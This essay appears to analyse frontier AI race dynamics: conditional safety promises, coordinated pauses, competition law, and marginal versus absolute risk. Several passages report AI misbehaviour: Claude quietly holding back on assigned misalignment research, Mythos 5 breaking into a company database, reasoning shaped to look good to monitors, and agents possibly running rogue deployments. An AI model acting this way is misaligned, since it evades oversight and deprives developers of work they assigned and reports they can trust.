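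A developer gives up less by delaying a release than by cancelling it, but the delay has to be long enough to affect rivals' plans. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, less than three weeks after Axios reported that the company was slowing the launch. The delay may have given OpenAI useful time for testing, but it seems unlikely to have changed the plans of a competitor whose next model was already in training.

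### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer might be willing to slow down if its rivals are careful too, or if its lead is large enough to allow a delay. Anthropic makes three promises of this kind in an appendix to its policy. Rivals that believe these promises have less reason to fear that Anthropic will exploit their caution.

| Scenario | Trigger | Promise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
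| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed while it still has a significant lead | Clear evidence about every competitor's progress, including unreleased models |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their overall protection for its own highly capable models, and delay as needed until it does | Strong evidence about all of these competitors' safeguards |
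| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay anything | Strong evidence that the safeguard works, and a good idea of its cost |

A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress and seems likely to speed it up further. If capability normally grows ninefold in a year by Anthropic's measure, doubling the pace would make it grow 81-fold in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. This standard is so demanding that AI could be doing a great deal of the company's research before either of the first two promises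 applies.

Even with such a model, Anthropic might never conclude that it is in the lead. Suppose it has five serious competitors and is 90% sure of each one that it won't soon have a highly capable model. If those judgements are independent, Anthropic can be only 59% sure that none of the five will. To be 95% sure of that, it would need to be about 99% sure about each, which is difficult when competitors keep their best models private. Anthropic's measurements of its own models are also getting less useful. In August it admitted that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

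The second scenario doesn't apply if even one frontier competitor can't show that it is careful. A competitor with good safeguards may also keep the details secret to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will then have to use its best judgement. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

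Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the table leaves out the most likely case, in which a strong competitor has worse safety measures and Anthropic has no significant lead. He presumes that Anthropic would then go ahead if it thought its own precautions were sufficiently better. He also objects that Anthropic judges the strength of its own argument and can change the policy whenever it likes. Outside reviewers offer some protection because they can criticise a weak argument, but they can't block a release. The policy requires a full external review if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers would need to judge the conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company.

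The starting point also matters. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy began with strong protections, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. The new one begins with weaker protections, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do so first or if it has a clear lead. If two companies would each rather match the other's level of care, it is stable for both to be careful and also stable for both to be careless. If both start out careless and wait for strong evidence that the other has changed, neither will change.

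The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had reached a new threshold, since doing so could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund largely accept the company's case for the change, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The third promise is the weakest and probably the most useful for now. It doesn't require a highly capable model, and a single competitor can trigger it by publishing a better safeguard. It could improve defences against misuse, theft and sabotage. But it covers only safeguards that Anthropic can copy without much expense, and a race puts developers under the most pressure to skip the expensive ones.

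### Agreements to slow down together

Under an agreement, a company wouldn't have to guess whether its rivals would slow down. Support for an agreement grew quickly in 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI called in June for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, after Anthropic made a similar statement. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

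On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to pace development. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They had not agreed on what "slow" would mean or who would check. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

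A shared trigger would make such an agreement more definite. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models, and stops publishing related research. The other developers hear about the failure and do the same. They all investigate, add precautions, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

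Two developers did something loosely similar in July 2026 without any agreement. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic also paused its riskier training tasks. Both companies were responding to a public accident that was hard to explain away, and they would probably find it harder to pause over a competitor's disputed test result.

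False alarms would also cause needless pauses. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance per year of failing a test by mistake, there is a 41% chance each year that at least one false alarm will stop everyone. Companies would therefore have a reason to choose tests that models rarely fail. The scheme also favors followers with no similar model, since they have nothing to pause and can spend the time catching up.

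Inspectors could check some parts of an agreement more easily than others. A very large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide from someone with access to the data centres. It is harder to check what researchers do with a model they already have, or whether many small experiments add up to a forbidden one. An inspector needs access to staff and internal records to check those things, as METR has begun to get at Anthropic. An inspector shared by the companies could tell each one whether the others were meeting their obligations without revealing the others' methods, which would supply some of the evidence that Anthropic's conditional promises lack.

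Amodei argues that an agreement among American companies to slow down can't delay them by more than their lead over developers in authoritarian countries, mainly China. If the lead is six months and the American companies halve their pace while Chinese developers keep theirs, the lead lasts a year. In that year the American companies make the progress they would have made in six months at their old pace, so the agreement delays them by six months. The delay would be longer if Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer new American models to distil.

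The companies could also make losing less costly by agreeing that the winner will share its gains. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if two teams have a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the loser gets nothing and the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3. If the winner has promised the loser 20% of the gains, the loser gets a quarter as much as the winner. That lowers the effective enmity to 0.75, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4. Complete safety would require a promise of about 41%, so promising a small share would change little. Money also may not reassure a company or government that fears how its rival would use power.

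OpenAI's charter contains a stronger version of this idea. If a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help it. Felstead observes that the charter doesn't define such a project or what counts as close, and gives only an example of what might trigger the promise. OpenAI could therefore keep competing in almost any situation without breaking the promise, by deciding that no rival qualifies. Helping a rival could also spread insights and weights to more people, a risk that sharing only profits avoids.

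### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's good and bad effects, but they condemn some kinds of agreement regardless of motive. These normally include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause by AI developers could look like such an agreement.

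Felstead assesses the risk under competition law of four ways to organise a pause. If each company decides for itself, the risk is small because the companies have no agreement. A contract to pause together carries considerable risk. Companies could also sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tells them all to stop when one model fails. That might persuade a court to weigh the benefits, but one company's failure would still restrict another's output. If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate competition law.

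The version of a pause that carries the least legal risk for the companies is therefore the least reassuring to their rivals, since each company can restart whenever it likes. This matters because a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is", as Anthropic puts it in a passage that Lawfare quotes.

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The complaint relies on the statements of September 12 and the employees' July letter, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually. Public endorsements of an essay seem closer to separate decisions than to a contract, so the case looks hard to win on those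 facts alone. It would be stronger if the companies had privately agreed who would pause and for how long, which they would need to do for the pause to work.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin, and OpenAI says it will develop voluntary standards with other companies with or without government support. A waiver looked unlikely in September. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hawley's worry is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could also use those talks to protect their profits.

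Uncertainty about the law can discourage much milder cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite caution from company lawyers as a central reason the companies don't work together more. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and in February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new ones, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, proposed that the new guidelines protect joint work on AI safety and security.

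In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead notes that testing unreleased models would give earlier warning. Sharing tests and accident reports doesn't require anyone to slow down, so it carries less legal risk than a pause. It can also reduce direct and sabotage risk without giving away training methods. It does less to reduce competitive pressure, because a company can share every accident report and still race its rivals.

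Sharing profits has a more basic legal problem. It makes a race safer by weakening each company's incentive to win, and competition law exists largely to preserve that incentive. A court might accept a limited arrangement, but the 41% share in the example would be hard to defend as anything other than an agreement not to compete. Companies that want a binding pause, or a large share of each other's profits, would probably need government authorisation.

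## Choosing between the goals when they conflict

A company that can't yet agree with its rivals to slow down has to decide how fast to go. It can hurry to build its next model, which would bring in money and better tools for safety research, or it can put more of its chips and staff into safety now. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives Magma fairly specific advice, but only for the period before AI makes AI software research about three times as fast.

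### Scaling fast and preparing early

In that period, Clymer wants Magma to improve its models at close to full speed. Magma can spend money and chips on safety as long as this slows its progress by no more than about 5%, which would delay a year's work by less than three weeks.

Clymer admits that this sounds reckless and defends it by weighing the benefits against the drawbacks. A more capable model gives Magma better AI labour, more convincing demonstrations of danger, and safety research on the kind of system that will matter later. It also helps Magma get investment, chips and influence with governments. The drawbacks are that Magma creates some risk directly, pressures its rivals, has less computing power left for safety, and sounds less credible when it warns people about AI.

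The conclusion assumes that models from this period can't yet do much extreme harm, and that there is so little political will to coordinate that nobody else would slow down if Magma did. If both are true, Magma would lose the benefits of speed by slowing down and gain very little safety. But if these models are already dangerous, or if rivals would slow down too, the case for speed is much weaker.

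Clymer expects both premises to become less true as AI improves. The benefits of speed should also shrink, because a slightly better model won't make a demonstration much more persuasive, and Magma will increasingly need better safety measures before it can trust its models' work. So Magma should probably slow down a lot at some point after the threefold speed-up, though Clymer finds it hard to say when.

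If current models are fairly harmless, it also makes sense to spend most safety resources on preparing for later ones. Magma would still do some work on current models, to protect its reputation and learn from real use. Clymer favours preparations that add a lot of safety for the resources they use, that other developers can copy, and that need an early start. The best candidates are publicising the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security. Technology for defending the world against dangerous AI ranks lower, because it will probably require AI of similar ability, which could then do much of the work itself.

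To prepare to use AI for safety research, Magma mostly needs to be able to check the AI's work. This requires reliable records of what AI agents do on its servers, ways to judge code that people can't easily follow, and tests that distinguish good safety research from research that only looks good. Clymer thinks developers who suddenly had powerful AI assistance would waste a lot of it, because so few people have thought hard about such tests.

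Anthropic's progress on these preparations has been uneven. On awareness, the company's research arm argued in June 2026 that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Tom's Hardware. On security, Anthropic had chosen and begun two "moonshot" research projects by April. Using AI for safety research has been harder. Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would misalign a model. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but held back on inventing new ones, and staff learned of this only three days later, when they read its notebook. Claude may have had decent reasons to refuse, but a safety team needs to know when its AI researcher isn't doing the work it was assigned.

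Hurrying can also damage the preparations themselves, a cost that Clymer doesn't list. Anthropic found that it had repeatedly and accidentally let its models' written reasoning influence their scores in training. This affected about 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic believes this did substantial damage in Mythos Preview. The company had thought it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more. A slower developer could make the same mistake but would have more time to find it before training the next model.

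### Whether AI has already sped up AI research

Clymer's advice applies only until AI software research goes three times as fast. Anthropic's policy uses a different threshold, a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. The two are easy to confuse. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also needs chips.

How the two thresholds compare depends on how chips and software combine. Clymer guesses that a threefold speed-up in software research would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, which is consistent with only half the work speeding up. If so, overall progress could never go more than twice as fast, even if software research took no time.

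Anthropic's own illustration gives a different result. Its ordinary ninefold year combines a tripling of computing power with a tripling of algorithmic efficiency, and doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, then

81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

so algorithms have to make three ordinary years of progress in one. Here a threefold speed-up in software progress is exactly enough to double the overall pace, because chips and algorithms improve side by side and neither waits for the other. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. A developer could therefore pass Clymer's turning point well before it reaches Anthropic's threshold.

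In August 2026 Anthropic judged that progress had not yet doubled, but the company was less confident than before, SiliconANGLE reported. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's index of general capability was still rising roughly on trend, apart from the Mythos models, which were several months ahead. Anthropic didn't think AI assistance had caused that jump. Mowshowitz finds it hard to reconcile the steady trend with how much seems to be happening. One possible explanation is that progress is getting harder and AI is making up the difference.

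Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning of self-reinforcing AI research that eventually brings a gain of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold in a single year. A doubling is small by comparison, but a developer would want its precautions ready by then, because it might not have much time afterwards.

The company's judgement in February had a weaker basis. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a small staff survey. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. This omission is serious because Clymer's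 turning point falls in that stage.

OpenAI has published more detailed figures. By September its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Research wasn't necessarily 3.1 times as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hadn't shown a matching increase in scientific output, and that its researchers also had much more computing power than before. Fortune (2026) adds that people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

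The agents also still needed human help. eWeek reported that people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that the agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. According to Fortune, high-level research planning made up only a minimal share of the work researchers gave them.

Agents would have to do roughly two-thirds of all research work to reach Clymer's threshold of a threefold speed-up. This assumes that they work instantly and that people do the rest at their usual speed. If agents did 40% of the work, research would go 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as fast. OpenAI's figures don't show what share its agents do. The calculation leaves out extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which could matter a great deal. Nobody has measured the speed-up well enough to say whether Clymer's early period is over at the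 leading companies.

Whatever the exact speed-up, scaling at full speed is harder to justify now than when Clymer recommended it, because the premises behind the advice have weakened. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that developers' internal agents could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge, and that they would have a motive for doing so. That is still far from a catastrophe, but it is harder to call such models harmless than it was in early 2025. The companies' leaders also became much more willing to discuss slowing down, although the US government did not.

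### Three ways the plan could end

Clymer has Magma work towards one of three end points after the speed-up. One is to make its human researchers obsolete by building an AI researcher and letting it take over the development of later models, including the safety work. The AI doesn't have to be vastly superhuman, but it has to finish the job as well as people would have. Clymer requires it to be at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them to account, and at least as capable as they are in everything relevant to safety, including foreseeing how its work will affect society.

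The models of 2026 don't meet the condition on trust. Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database during an exercise, and a company would not put a researcher who had done that in charge of training its next model. Ability could also be a problem. A commenter on Clymer's post suggests that AI might automate the objective parts of research before the parts that need judgement, and wants Magma to develop wise AI advisers before it hands anything over. Mowshowitz thinks automated AI research would probably go badly by default, even if no model set out to do harm. He complains that Anthropic's planned precautions don't address the concentration of power or very rapid technological change.

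Another end point is a coordinated pause of more than about four months. People could then enjoy the benefits of AI that is about as capable as they are before anyone built something far more dangerous. Clymer prefers this outcome to the others if Magma can get it. A shorter pause wouldn't count, because Magma would soon have to decide again whether to hand over the research.

The last is what Clymer calls "self-destruction", where Magma slows down alone and lets its rivals overtake it. This frees staff and chips for safety and may take some pressure off the leaders. Giving up its own chance to lead also makes Magma's calls for a pause more credible, because governments might otherwise suspect that it only wants time to catch up.

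Clymer's rule for choosing is simple:

- If a coordinated pause is plausible, aim for that.
- If it isn't, and Magma can probably keep up with the leaders, automate the research and continue.
- If it isn't, and the leaders will probably leave Magma far behind, self-destruct and spend much more on safety.

Clymer is much less sure what Magma should do without a pause. The reasoning is based on how long Magma's influence will last. A company among the leaders can keep doing relevant safety research and acquiring chips, and it can still self-destruct later. A company six months behind may run out of time to do these things. If a reckless leader fully automates its research and its AI then improves very quickly, the slower company might have only a few months left for its safety work to affect the outcome.

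The rule depends on what counts as "plausible", and Clymer gives no probability. It would be odd for a 5% chance of a pause to override everything else. But Magma can negotiate and help to develop inspection methods while it continues to train models, so it need not give up much at first by aiming for a pause, though it will face a harder choice if the talks fail. After the public statements of September 2026, a pause is plausible enough to justify a serious effort. Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the industry to pace development "as soon as possible".

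### Stopping alone

One reader of Clymer's post believed that Magma should self-destruct even if it wasn't leading, but also that the other companies would pity it and keep going. The reader noticed that these beliefs were incompatible and tried to work out what would really happen. The reader thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other important actors would listen if OpenAI, the leader at the time, shut down because its AI had done something extremely dangerous. The reader expected them to ignore a trailing company that did the same.

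Another commenter replied that instead of simply closing, Magma should spend everything it has left on safety research, lobbying for regulation, or whatever else would help. Suppose a company has $10 billion in the bank and spends $500 million a year on safety. If it stops building frontier models and spends the $10 billion on safety over two years, its annual safety budget rises tenfold. That could do some good even if no rival follows its example.

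But the company wouldn't get ten times as much useful research. Good safety researchers are scarce, and its best model would soon be too old to reveal much about the leaders' systems. Engineers who wanted to work at the frontier would join competitors and take their knowledge with them. Investors might also replace the managers before they spent the money. Self-destruction therefore makes most sense for the company Clymer has in mind, which is falling behind and would lose most of its influence anyway. A leading company would lose more by stopping, but rivals and governments would also be more likely to notice.

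### Five developers and a shared risk

A company that carries on has to explain why the risk is acceptable. It can base its explanation on absolute risk, which is all the risk its models pose, or on marginal risk, which is only the risk they add to what other developers' models already pose.

Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause if it couldn't keep the risk from its models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 of the policy dropped that implied promise in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

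Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had not worked as planned. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act. But its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and the tests weren't good enough to prove that it was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

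The old promise was also less firm than it looked. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor would soon pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund think that in 2026 the company could have paused as promised, kept the promise but relied on the exception, or dropped the promise openly. Relying on the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They prefer dropping the promise openly, but acknowledge that a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

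A simple example shows what the collective problem is. Suppose each of five developers has a model with an independent 1% chance per year of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% per year

If one developer shuts down, the chance falls only to 3.9%. Each of the five can truthfully say that it adds about one percentage point and that most of the danger would remain without it. If the public would accept at most 1% in total, each developer has to reduce its own risk to about 0.2%, and none can bring the total that low by itself, even by shutting down.

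The marginal risk of misuse can be smaller still. Suppose there is a 5% chance that terrorists cause a catastrophe as long as at least one poorly guarded model is available. If there are five such models, removing any one leaves the chance at 5%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, although the developers are together responsible for the full 5%.

Courts have faced this kind of problem before. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

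Williams and colleagues also doubt that the marginal risk of misuse is zero. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, and may use the most famous one instead. They may find it hard to switch models, or may be able to do more damage with two models than with one. Small increases can also add up. If each of the five developers loosens its safeguards twice, adding half a percentage point of risk each time, the total risk rises by five points.

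Still, marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions. If a safeguard is expensive and attackers can easily use another model instead, the developer may do more good by spending the money on research. Williams and colleagues accept comparisons with a fixed baseline, such as the AI available in 2023, but object to a baseline that gets worse whenever a competitor does. A developer can reasonably use marginal risk to choose between precautions, but not to show that the total risk is acceptable. Whether the total is acceptable concerns everyone exposed to the danger, so a government is better placed to decide that than any of the five companies.

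### What the companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic has since rewritten its clause.

| Framework | What competitors' models can affect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The safeguards it requires of itself | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
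| Anthropic, July 2026 | Its case for going ahead when risk across the industry is high | Explain the comparison, the benefits and its advocacy; if the comparison plays a major role, get approval from the board and an oversight trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards it requires of itself | Confirm the rival's weakness rigorously, announce the change, add no meaningful risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
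| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The security levels it recommends | Similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches its "critical" threshold | The harmful scenario would not occur without this particular model |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | How much ability a model is judged to add | Comparison includes models with open weights |
| Amazon, February 2025 | How much help a model is judged to add | Comparison is with public research and tools, which may include models |

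OpenAI's clause is the strictest about lowering safeguards because it doesn't let the company go as low as its least careful rival, though OpenAI could still lower its safeguards most of the way to that level. The clause also assumes that OpenAI can find out how good a rival's safeguards are, which is difficult when companies keep them partly secret. Developers struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

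Meta's definition has a more basic flaw. If two companies release equally dangerous models, an attacker could use either, so the attack doesn't depend on one particular model and neither reaches the threshold. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and it may be stricter than the wording suggests.

Anthropic's newer policy requires the fullest public explanation. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk that others have already created. If the comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve it without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high enough to require the extra analysis. The policy also sets no level of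 risk at which the company must stop, apart from its conditional promises about competitors.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths. AI companies can make that argument because they largely set their own standards. If a regulator applied one standard to all of them, they would have much less need for the argument.

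### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic acknowledges that it speeds up AI development elsewhere, but argues that the world is better off if it keeps developing AI at the frontier. Its February report grouped the benefits under beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about AI. According to Mowshowitz, the examples in the August report include holding back Mythos Preview while defenders used it to repair software, refusing to allow certain military and surveillance uses, supporting safety laws, and publishing Anthropic's own failures.

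Some of these benefits require a frontier model. A company without one couldn't have given defenders early access to Mythos Preview or discovered how such a model behaves inside a large developer. But anyone can support a safety law, and an outside group can publish research on models that are a few months old. Anthropic should count only the benefits it would lose by dropping back from the frontier, and compare them with the harm it does by pushing others to go faster. It hasn't published a numerical comparison, which would be difficult to do well.

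Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with several of the benefits but points out that the company can't be objective about whether it should exist in its present form. He sees both sides and thinks much depends on what Anthropic does in the future. That is fair, but it makes the argument hard to test, because a company can always say that its real contribution will come later, when its position at the frontier matters most.

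Anthropic's public statements make its position look awkward, though not necessarily inconsistent. In its June report on self-improving AI, the company wrote that effectively slowing development "would likely be a good thing", a passage quoted in a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues Anthropic still understated the danger. A company can believe this and continue at speed if it also believes that slowing down alone would achieve little, which is the same premise about political will that Clymer relies on. As that premise weakens, so does Anthropic's case for continuing at its present speed, although it may still have a case for staying in business at a slower pace.

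Employees face a smaller version of the same choice. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called on people who care about safety to quit. Leaving has some of the advantages of self-destruction. It takes skilled workers out of the race, and someone who has given up a well-paid job is more believable when warning the public. If enough people left together, they could also slow a company down, which no single resignation would do.

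The main argument against leaving is that the company will continue with less careful people. This argument is stronger for some jobs than for others. Somebody who makes models more capable contributes directly to the race, so leaving has a fairly clear benefit. Somebody who reads the logs for signs of sabotage may be hard to replace, and may be the only person able to notice a disaster early. But noticing helps only if the company responds, and at OpenAI nobody escalated the signs that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. Safety staff whose managers routinely ignore such warnings have a much weaker reason to stay.
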